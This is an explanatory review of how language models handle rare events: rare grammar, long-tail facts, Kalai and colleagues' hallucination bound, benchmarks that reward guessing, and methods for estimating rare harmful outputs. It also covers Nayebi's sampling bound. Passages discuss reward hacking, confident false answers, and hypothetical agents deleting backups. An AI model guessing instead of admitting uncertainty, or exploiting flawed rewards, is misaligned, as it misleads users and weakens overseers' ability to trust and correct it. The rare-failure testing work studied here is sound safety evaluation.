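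Each test item compared the correct form with four corrupted ones, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". A model passed an item only if it scored the correct form above all four, after an adjustment for how common the individual words were. The models passed about 70% of the items. Misra and Mahowald then removed all 2,448 examples of the correct form from the training data and trained new models on what was left. The new models still passed 47%.

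Misra and Mahowald put chance performance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin flips. A model that scored the five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time, which is a fairer baseline and still well below 47%. Their search for examples could have missed some, but a check suggested that this would not matter. When they deliberately left 300 examples of an ungrammatical variant in the training data, those examples had almost no effect.

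Some word orders were harder for the models to learn than others. When Misra and Mahowald replaced the real construction with the ungrammatical "five beautiful a days", models trained on thousands of such phrases passed only 37% of the matching tests. Models trained without any examples of the real construction scored higher on tests of it, so they must have learned it from something else in the training text.

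Misra and Mahowald removed related forms from the training data one group at a time to find out which ones helped models learn the construction in "a beautiful five days". Some common phrases treat a quantity as a single thing, as in "a few days" or "six months is a long time". Removing these phrases as well as the construction itself made the construction 36.5% less likely on average. The models also relied on adjectives following "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they look the most similar to the construction. Removing a large random sample of text did less harm, so the results were not simply due to having less text.

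Models also learned the construction better when they saw it with many different adjectives and nouns than when they saw the same number of examples with fewer distinct words. A developer who wants a model to learn a rare pattern may therefore gain more from varied examples than from repeated ones. The experiment covers one English construction and tests only whether models recognise its form, not whether they understand it. Still, it shows that rarity in the training data does not by itself prevent learning.

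### Facts that no pattern supplies

A model can learn the phrase "a beautiful five days" because the rest of English contains evidence about it. Learning a million people's birthdays, however, doesn't help it predict the next person's, because no rule links names to birthdays.

Many rare facts appear in the training data only a few times. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on such facts, including those about little-used languages, customs from regions with a small presence online, specialist subjects and poorly digitised history. On average, a fact changes a model's weights in proportion to how often it appears, so later training on common material can overwrite a rare fact. Models also store more features than they have dimensions to separate, and the resulting interference affects rare features most. A model may also fail to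 output a rare fact it has retained, because common methods of choosing the next word discard the least likely candidates.

Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that larger models lose less of this knowledge. To that extent, the failure comes from limited resources. More parameters or more mentions of a fact would help, but the resources needed rise steeply as facts become rarer.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to match its training text will make false statements, at a predictable rate, about facts that never appear in that text. Their argument compares producing valid text with recognising it.

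### How the error bound works

Suppose every plausible statement is either valid or an error, and the training text contains only valid ones. Let |E| be the number of errors. A test contains a mix of statements, half drawn from the training distribution and half picked at random from the errors. We can use a language model to classify them by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting the rest.

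Let *a* be the share of errors that this rule accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates an accepted error with probability at least *a*.

Let *b* be the share of valid statements that the rule rejects. If the model is calibrated, its output falls below the threshold as often as the training text does, so it generates rejected statements with probability *b*. At most |V| of these statements are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model therefore generates rejected errors with a probability of at least *b* − |V|/|E|. If calibration is imperfect, this bound falls by δ, the difference between how often the model's output and the training text exceed the threshold.

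Adding the two kinds of error gives a total of at least *a* + *b* − |V|/|E| − δ. Each half of the test contributes half of the recognition error, which is therefore (*a* + *b*)/2. This gives the bound of Kalai and colleagues:

generation error ≥ 2 × recognition error − |V|/|E| − δ.

A model that has never seen a particular person's birthday has 365 possible dates to choose from, of which 364 are wrong. If it is calibrated and must name a date, it gives each one a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule rejects every date, so it classifies all the wrong dates correctly and the one correct date incorrectly, and the recognition error is one half. The bound requires a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

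The same inequality covers errors with other causes. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. After "out of", it cannot use a pronoun from earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both versions are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid this error. The bound alone therefore doesn't show whether an error is avoidable, which depends on why recognition fails.

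### Counting what the training data left out

To turn the bound into a prediction, we need to know how often questions concern facts the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this using only the data already collected. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of these concern people who are mentioned exactly once. If we set aside one mention at random, its subject has a 20% chance of appearing nowhere in the rest. The next new mention is much like the one we set aside, so it has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new.

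This share of mentions is the singleton rate. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, so a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The number of facts seen once is used to estimate how many others the model has never seen. The facts seen once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised them all.

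The precise theorem has further correction terms. Let *s* be the singleton rate, *N* the number of training examples and *m* the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

generation error ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

For a perfectly calibrated model with *s* = 20% and *m* = 364, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 7.7% with a million training examples and at least 18.0% with 100 million. With 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, with 100 million examples, some calibrated method has an error of at most 20.1%. For large data sets, the singleton rate is therefore close to both the minimum error and the error that a calibrated method can achieve.

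Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which they posted in 2023 and published in 2024. It linked hallucination to facts that appear only once in the training data, but did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". The 2025 paper adds both, and the comparison between generating and recognising.

### What the bound assumes

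The theorem about singletons assumes that the answers are arbitrary, so knowing some of them does not help with the rest. This is nearly true of birthdays, but a person's name often gives a clue to their nationality, which a model can use to err less often than the bound. The theorem also assumes that questions arrive with the same frequencies as in the training data. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the error rate will be higher than predicted from the singleton rate.

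Calibration is the premise that developers can most easily change. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, because if a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would lower its training loss. A model that has finished learning should therefore have little mismatch left. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

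A model can avoid all errors by giving up calibration. Suppose the training text always answers questions about birthdays with a date, but a model always replies "I don't know". All of the model's output lies above the threshold and none of the training answers do, so δ = 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. Their bound therefore applies to base models but not to every possible assistant, whereas proofs by diagonalisation show that every computable model must fail on some input.

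### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but assistants still state falsehoods afterward. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to tests that give no credit for abstaining. On such a test, a model that is 30% confident in its best guess scores 0.3 points on average by answering and zero by saying that it doesn't know.

To set the penalty for a wrong answer, they propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, with each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a confidence of *c*, the expected score from answering is

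*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*, so a model gains from answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. The table applies the formula to a guess with 30% confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | guess |
| 25% | 1/3 | 0.07 | guess |
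| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | abstain |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.

Guessing can raise a model's leaderboard score substantially. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that guesses will get about 72 right and 28 wrong, while the one that abstains will get 60 right and none wrong. Ordinary grading, which doesn't penalize errors, puts the guessing model about 12 points ahead. With a penalty of one point per error, it scores about 44 and falls 16 points behind.

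Other researchers had already penalised wrong answers in specialised tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more such tests won't be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Most of the specialised tests also didn't disclose the penalty to models, so its size could determine whether a cautious model or one that guesses more scored best. A model given the penalty can adjust how confident it must be before it answers.

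The survey shows that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of their guessing it causes. Benchmarks influence which models a developer releases and promotes, while post-training rewards change the model directly. The argument about grading applies to training only to the extent that these rewards resemble the benchmarks, and companies seldom publish them.

### Whether models can learn to abstain

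No system can know a person's birthday if it has neither seen the date nor has a way to look it up, which is a fundamental limit. Stating a date anyway is a training artefact if developers can teach the model to abstain with acceptable trade-offs. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer.

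If that is right, models with similar abilities should be able to differ widely in how often they abstain. The website Live in the Future reports relevant figures from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis. The test's hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In 2026 the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The three models scored 60, 57 and 57 on the company's general index of ability.

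GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate of 86% means about 37 wrong answers and 6 abstentions per 100 questions. With the same accuracy and Claude's rate, it would have given about 15 wrong answers and abstained 28 times. These figures are second-hand, and the companies' training differs in too many ways to identify grading as the cause of the difference. But they suggest that a model's general ability does not determine its tendency to guess.

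Post-training can also discourage guessing. Badhe and colleagues describe research in which training on human preferences taught models to hedge or decline obscure questions, and to refuse harmless ones. This complicates the claim that post-training rewards guessing, but supports the view that the behaviour depends on what developers reward. In the two-model example, the model that abstained also gave up 12 correct answers, which a user who can easily check them might have wanted.

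To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some measure of its confidence. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, of which 87 remained after some exclusions. Its stated probabilities were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as actual chances of success. A model like this might abstain too often or too seldom if told to answer only above 75% confidence. A developer could still use its ranking by measuring how often it succeeds at each stated level and moving the cut-off accordingly. Open conjectures are an extreme case, and the result may not carry over to questions about facts.

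### Looking the answer up

A model that can look up a birthday does not need to have memorised it. Retrieval puts documents in the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it, and the singleton rate of the training data no longer sets a minimum error. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. Fine-tuning a model on new facts is a less reliable alternative. Kalai and colleagues also cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

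Retrieval does not change the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing conclusive, a model graded only on correct answers still scores higher by answering than by abstaining. Retrieval also does little to prevent errors that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting letters. In a peer-reviewed version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues list retrieval among the effective remedies but report that hallucinations persist in the most advanced models.

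Specialist work also requires models to interpret the information they find. Badhe and colleagues describe a study of rare diseases in which open-source models missed about 60% of the diagnoses, even when the prompt listed the patient's relevant signs and symptoms. The models had to connect those signs to a disease that their training data seldom mentioned. A search tool could supply a description of the disease, but only if the model or its user thought to look for it. If nobody has written the answer down, search cannot help, and a model can avoid a wrong answer only by abstaining.

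## Rare events in use and rare harmful behaviour

Rare events also cause problems after training, when a model may overlook a rare event in its inputs or testers may miss a rare behaviour in its outputs. These two problems need separate treatment.

### How models respond to a rare fault

People who monitor a machine tend to check it less when it rarely fails. Mao tested whether language models show a similar pattern. Mao hypothesized that a model would explain failures at greater length as they became rarer and more surprising, until they were so rare that it treated them as noise.

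The three models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each called a tool up to 50 times per session. Mao tested five approaches to requesting explanations, including asking right after each failure, asking once at the end of a batch of calls, and never asking. A message announced the failure in half of the sessions, and the model had to notice it in the rest. For the three lowest failure rates, Mao placed a single failure in each session. The model first saw a note describing the 1,000 to 10,000 successes that such a rate implies, then a run of sample successes, and then the failure.

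The length of the models' explanations depended more on how Mao asked for them than on the failure rate. When Mao asked at the end of a batch, the explanations averaged 32 to 43 words at every rate. When Mao asked straight after a failure, the average peaked at 28 words when one call in 20 failed and was 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. Without a request, the models wrote almost nothing about failures.

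Mao describes the rise to 28 words as confirmed, but a regression on 210 individual failures could not distinguish the pattern from a flat line (p = 0.814 for the curvature) and explained less than 1% of the variation in length. Stated confidence at the failures themselves changed little with rarity, averaging about 53% at the three lowest rates and 51% at the higher ones. Overall average confidence seemed to rise with rarity, from about 53% to between 73% and 90%, but those averages include answers from before any failure, when the models in the forced-failure sessions always gave 100%.

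Announcing the failure had a clearer effect. In the sessions where Mao asked straight away, Llama reported zero confidence after all 35 announced failures. In the forced-failure sessions of this kind, all three models called every announced failure unusual. Without an announcement, Llama called the failure unusual in two of three sessions and Mistral gave mixed answers in all three. Qwen called the result normal in two, even though it correctly described the invalid checksum, a code used to detect corrupted data.

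These numbers are small, but Kraishan's separate experiment with six models found a similar contrast between explicit errors and plausible wrong values. Neither experiment shows that models overlook faults because they are rare. Mao also told the models not to check the tool's output themselves, which many deployed agents could do. If a model recognises the fault when given a different question or an automatic alert, its earlier failure to report it was not due to a fundamental limit.

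It is also unclear how a model could tell that a fault is rare. The models in this study do not remember earlier sessions, so they can learn that a tool fails once in 10,000 calls only from text in the prompt. Without that text, a model cannot distinguish a fault it encounters once a year from one it encounters daily. Rarity in use may therefore affect the model's behaviour less than it affects the work of the people who train and test it, because they have few examples to work with.

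### Why training leaves rare failures in place

Training lowers a model's average loss, which a rare failure hardly changes. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give this as a reason why models can still produce highly undesirable outputs on a few inputs. Suppose a model fails badly on one of every million training examples, with a loss of 20, and has a loss of 2 on the rest. Correcting the failure by bringing its loss down to 2 would lower the average by 0.000018. Bringing the loss on all the other examples down from 2 to 1.99998 would lower it more.

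Reinforcement learning has a related weakness, because it can penalise only the outputs that a model produces during training. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that undesirable outputs are often frequent in newly trained models, and that post-training and other safeguards then make them improbable. The rarer an output becomes, the fewer chances training has to penalise it. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million times, and training samples 100,000 replies, the dangerous reply has only about a 10% chance of appearing.

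As with the exceptional film reviews, giving the rare cases extra weight can help, but only if developers know what to look for.

A language model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from its full distribution cannot completely rule out any harmful output. This limit is fundamental, but it may have no practical importance, because an output with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ will never appear. Developers can also avoid the limit by discarding the least likely tokens or filtering what the model produces. Safety therefore depends on how often harmful outputs occur.

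### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Testers who see no failures in *n* trials can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
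|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Even a test of three million replies cannot exclude a failure rate that would harm hundreds of users of a popular assistant. If one reply failed during the test, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would require about 4.7 million replies instead of about 3 million.

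Testers can easily misread a short test with no failures. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a session of 50 calls has a 95% chance of no failures. In an early version of the analysis, the models' explanations appeared to get much worse at the three lowest failure rates, but there had been no failures there for the models to explain. Mao then forced failures at those rates.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Three million ordinary questions reveal little about an agent that will have access to a company's files. The rule further assumes that a person or program recognises every failure. A program that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce about 300 false alarms in a test of three million, which people would have to review. If the program misses half of the real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

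More trials lower the bound but never bring it to zero, so this is a resource limit. A tester who can only draw random samples cannot avoid it by analysing the results more cleverly. With fewer than about 1/*p* trials, a model that fails with probability *p* will often show no failures, which makes it indistinguishable from one that never fails.

### Nayebi's bound on sampling

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a related bound on what it takes for parties to agree approximately on the expected value of an objective, such as how safe an outcome is. The parties may be people or AI systems, and they begin with different beliefs about the state of the world. In the version relevant here, they cannot calculate one another's expectations exactly, so they estimate them by sampling from one another's beliefs.

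The bound depends on how far apart the parties start. When each party has a single probability distribution, Nayebi measures this distance, ν, by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible state. For any procedure of this sampling kind, there is a case in which the parties start at least ν apart and need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before they exchange their first message (Proposition 5).

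Suppose two parties agree about everything except whether an agent might delete all of a company's backups. One gives this a probability of one in a million and the other gives it zero. Samples drawn from the first party's beliefs include the deletion about once in a million draws, and until it appears, they look the same as samples drawn from the second party's beliefs.

The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/ν, which is manageable for many events. To get exponential growth, Nayebi chooses a case in which ν is about e⁻ᴰ, where *D* is the number of possible states in the task. The number of samples then grows like eᴰ, which is about 485 million for 20 states and about 3 × 10⁴³ for 100 states.

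The exponential sample requirement comes from assuming that the disputed state is exponentially improbable, not from the large number of states alone. If the disputed state had a probability of one in 100, about 100 samples would probably reveal it. If the probability were one in a million, about a million samples would be enough, whether the task had 100 states or a trillion.

An event with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ would normally not matter, because it would almost certainly never happen in a billion uses. It becomes important if something makes it more likely, such as a user who deliberately tries to cause it. Training can also raise its probability through reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. A model trained on a flawed reward may move towards states that random sampling almost never reaches.

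Proposition 5 supports the claim that no procedure of this kind can guarantee, with far fewer than 1/ν samples, that the parties have found every difference of size ν. Nayebi draws a stronger conclusion from it, that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces with finite samples. But reward hacking also requires that the reward be wrong in some unsampled state, that the model be able to reach that state, and that training lead the model there. The proposition doesn't address any of these conditions. It also doesn't rule out that a model learns the right behaviour from common states and applies it in rare ones.

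Proposition 5 is a worst-case result about a class of procedures. Nayebi also supports the claim of inevitability with a bound on how much communication agreement requires between parties with unlimited computing power, but this likewise doesn't measure how often a trained model exploits its reward. Nayebi's practical advice is easier to accept. Since nobody can cover every state evenly, oversight should concentrate on the parts of a task where a mistake would be most dangerous.

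### Testing dangerous situations directly

An agent that has the opportunity to delete backups in one use out of every 10,000, and wrongly does so in 1% of those cases, has an overall failure rate of one in a million. Random testing would need about three million failure-free trials to rule that rate out. If testers can create the dangerous situation at will, they need only about 300 failure-free trials to rule out a failure rate above 1% within it. Multiplying 1% by the frequency of the situation gives the same overall bound of one in a million with 10,000 times fewer trials.

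Testers can run fewer trials because they know which situation is dangerous. The 300 trials don't cover the other 9,999 uses out of every 10,000, where the agent might fail in a way nobody anticipated. Testers also need to know how often the dangerous situation occurs. If it occurs in one use out of 100 instead of one in 10,000, the same test with no failures is consistent with an overall failure rate of one in 10,000.

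In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail. Finding such an input shows that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Developers can still use such inputs to correct faults or decide which situations to test.

An artificial test may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the sessions with forced failures, for example, Mao replaced about half of the models' replies with prewritten text to save time. In the ordinary sessions where nobody asked for explanations, Llama had repeatedly given confidence scores unprompted, and in several sessions these fell gradually from 100 to zero. In the forced sessions, it gave only one score each time, always 100.

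### Estimating a rate without waiting for failures

Engineers and physicists have long needed to estimate the probability of events too rare to observe by random sampling, and several recent papers adapt their methods to language models. Some of these methods address failures caused by unusual inputs, while others address failures in which the model happens to produce an unusual output in response to an ordinary input.

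Biased sampling, also called importance sampling, uses a modified model that produces the rare event more often. Each output that contains the event is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one half under the modified model. In 1,000 samples from the modified model, about 500 contain the event, with an average weight of two in a million. Adding up these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives one in a million, the event's probability under the original model.

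Yang and colleagues created the modified model by using LoRA to train the original to produce the event. A penalty kept the modified model close to the original, because a model that produced the event in only one way would give misleading weights. They tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For most events, a chosen token had to appear within the next 10 to 50 tokens.

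The table compares how many samples are needed for 95% of estimates of an event's probability in GPT-2 Small to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The single-token figures are averages over ten events. The three-word events had to occur within ten tokens.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Biased samples | Computing cost compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
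| One token within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 949 times lower |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times lower |
| "the", "was" and "and", in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | about 59 times higher |

The method uses compute to train the modified model, so it is a poor choice for events that ordinary sampling can find quickly. It is most useful for very rare events. With only 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value. The method was less accurate on Gemma-2, where it needed about four times as many samples as on GPT-2 for comparable events.

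The same idea has produced smaller gains on harmful outputs. Yang and colleagues report that Angell and colleagues (2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing for harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity instead of its weights, which required some examples of the harmful output. For much rarer failures, finding those examples may be as hard as finding the failure itself.

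Splitting into levels breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, could be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability. With 1,000 independent samples at each step, testers could estimate each step's probability to within about 10% and their product, the probability of the whole event, to within about 23%. Random testing would need roughly 19 million samples to estimate the event's probability as accurately.

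Parulekar and Liu apply this to models with one, two and four layers. They estimate how often a chosen token is the model's top prediction when the input is random. Their method starts with a population of internal activation patterns and scores each by how close the chosen token is to being the top prediction. It discards the lowest-scoring patterns, copies the others, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats with a higher threshold until the token is the top prediction.

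They compared their estimates with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which Wu and Hilton (2025) had obtained from more than four billion random inputs. Methods that search for inputs that produce a given token often found none for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. This is misleading in the same way as a test that finds no failures because it was too short. An older method based on the model's internal activity avoided this problem but overestimated the probabilities, especially the smallest ones. The splitting method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

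Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might prefer a method that overestimates, but a developer with few people to investigate alarms might not.

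Dorman and colleagues borrow a technique from statistical physics. They repeatedly cut a completion at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours unusual text. They then correct for the bias this rule introduces. They apply the technique to an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories to estimate, among other things, how often it writes something very difficult to read.

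Yang and colleagues tested this technique with 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method. The technique accurately estimated the frequency of moderately frequent events but found no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000. The comparison favours their own method, which they also ran and tuned, so an independent test would be useful.

Testers can extrapolate from the failures they can measure to those they cannot. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this with models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. According to Parulekar and Liu, the team measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful behaviour, then used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast the risk from many more prompts. In a simplified example, the worst of 100 prompts might produce the behaviour once in a billion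 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 once in ten million. If the pattern continued, the worst of 10,000 would produce it once in 100,000. The forecast could fail if users write a kind of prompt that the test set did not include.

### Where the estimates remain unchecked

To check an estimate, researchers need to know the true probability. Ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion runs to measure a probability of one in a billion with a standard error of 10%. Yang and colleagues avoided this for single tokens because a language model calculates the probability of every possible next token at each step. They add up the probabilities of the token they are studying until it first appears, so every run gives useful information, even if the token never appears. There is no equally simple way to calculate the probability that an agent will delete a database after a long series of actions.

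Reference values are uncertain even in simpler tests. Parulekar and Liu relied on roughly four billion inputs, in which an event with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times, so chance alone could easily make the measured rate 50% too high or too low. The accuracy figures for the smallest probabilities also come from small models and mostly concern single words, which matter little to developers of much larger agents. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for complex real-world failures remain hard to verify.

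These methods nevertheless show that the 3/*n* rule does not limit every tester. Someone with access to a model's weights and a precise definition of the failure can sometimes estimate a rate near one in a billion from a thousand samples. An outside tester who can only send prompts lacks that advantage, and so does a developer who has not thought of the failure.

Biased sampling can also give a wrong estimate without any visible sign of error. For example, an agent might be able to delete a database in two ways, while the modified model finds only one of them. If the other way accounts for 99% of the deletions, the estimate will be 100 times too low, yet repeated runs may agree closely. A low estimate may therefore mean that the failure is rare, or that the sampling missed the main way it happens.

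## How models handle conflicts between values

Everyone agrees that an agent has failed if it wrongly deletes a database, so the difficulty is measuring how often that happens. When two values conflict, people may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Even a clearly bad answer can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

### Four faults in one dilemma

Suppose a friend bakes a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. Honesty and kindness call for different replies. A user who asks a model for advice could encounter four different faults:

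- *Unstable answers.* The model recommends the truth when the user asks "What should I say?" and a compliment when the user asks "What would you say?", although the situation is the same.
- *Unwanted weights.* The model gives the same advice however the user words the question, but it gives kindness more weight than the developer intended.
- *Neglect.* The model pursues kindness and ignores honesty altogether. It recommends a compliment even if the friend is about to spend their savings on opening a bakery.
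- *Unsettled target.* Two models give different advice and neither is wrong, because nobody has decided which answer is right.

A single bad answer does not reveal the fault behind it. If a model recommends a compliment instead of the truth, a tester has to reword the question to check whether the answer changes, then raise the stakes to check whether the model ignores honesty. A model that considers honesty but gives it less weight than the developer wants would still switch to the truth once enough depended on it. If the developer has never decided how blunt the advice should be, no test can show that the model is too blunt.

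### Stated and revealed priorities

A model's stated preferences are its answers to general questions, such as whether honesty matters more than kindness. Its revealed preferences are its choices in particular dilemmas. A gap between the two suggests unstable answers, but *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that its size depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

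Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which Chiu and colleagues had drawn from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The models first compared pairs of values in the abstract, then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 detailed dilemmas. Mahajan's team ranked the values from each set of answers and compared the rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

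Earlier studies mostly forced models to pick a side. Mahajan and colleagues also let them answer that they had no preference or that the choice depended on the circumstances.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher: for Llama 3.1 405B, ρ rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
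| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When neutral answers were available, models chose them for 48% to 100% of the abstract questions. "It depends" is a sensible reply to whether honesty matters more than kindness when the question doesn't describe a specific situation. If a model is forced to choose, the preference it states may not be stable, and its later choice in a dilemma can then look inconsistent. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the remaining preferences were firmer and better matched the models' choices in the dilemmas.

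The low agreement in the last row does not show that models act against their stated values. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, and the comparison excluded only those that did so more than 99% of the time. A ranking of 16 values could therefore be based on as few as 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas.

Some inconsistency probably remains after better measurement, because many values still rank differently at a ρ of 0.7. When neutral answers were allowed only for the abstract questions, more capable models tended to show closer agreement. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58 (p = 0.02), but the linear correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

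Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. This helped a few models but often reduced agreement, including for all the Claude models. In an earlier study, Liu and colleagues improved alignment by about 23% with a list of three values, but by only about 4% with six.

Ranking values may be the wrong kind of instruction, because placing honesty above kindness does not settle what a model should do when a small evasion would spare someone great distress. Mahajan and colleagues changed only prompts and answer options, so their results suggest that part of the gap comes from how it was measured, but do not show whether different training would remove the rest.

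### Measuring the weights in a polite answer

The cake dilemma comes from a study of politeness by Yoon and colleagues (2020), in which people described someone's cake, poem or presentation by choosing from four descriptions and their negations. People who wanted to be both informative and kind often chose indirect criticism, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing". Yoon and colleagues explained these choices with a formula for how speakers balance their goals. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same situations, with ratings from one to five stars, and fitted the formula to the models' answers.

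The probability of choosing a remark *u* is

P(*u*) ∝ exp(α × [ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × presentation]).

The information term is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating. The kindness term is the average rating the listener infers, on the assumption that people prefer to hear that their work is good. The presentation term measures how well the remark conveys the priorities the speaker wants to appear to have. The number φ describes those priorities, from 0 (wholly kind) to 1 (wholly informative). The weights ω₁ to ω₃ show how much each goal counts, and α shows how closely the speaker's choices follow the total.

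To see what the weights do, suppose a listener who hears "terrible" has an 80% chance of working out that the cake deserves one star, and guesses 1.2 stars on average. With "not amazing", the chance is 30% and the average guess is 2.2 stars. The information term favours "terrible" by ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, and the kindness term favours "not amazing" by 1. If we ignore presentation and set α to 5, weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness make "terrible" about seven times as likely as "not amazing". Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead make "not amazing" nearly three times as likely as "terrible".

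Murthy and colleagues first examined models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Without any instruction about goals, the models that reasoned before answering presented themselves as more informative. On average, φ was 0.23 higher with a small reasoning budget than with none, and 0.21 higher with a medium one. For Google and OpenAI, however, the tests with and without reasoning used different models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4o, so other differences in training may explain part of the effect.

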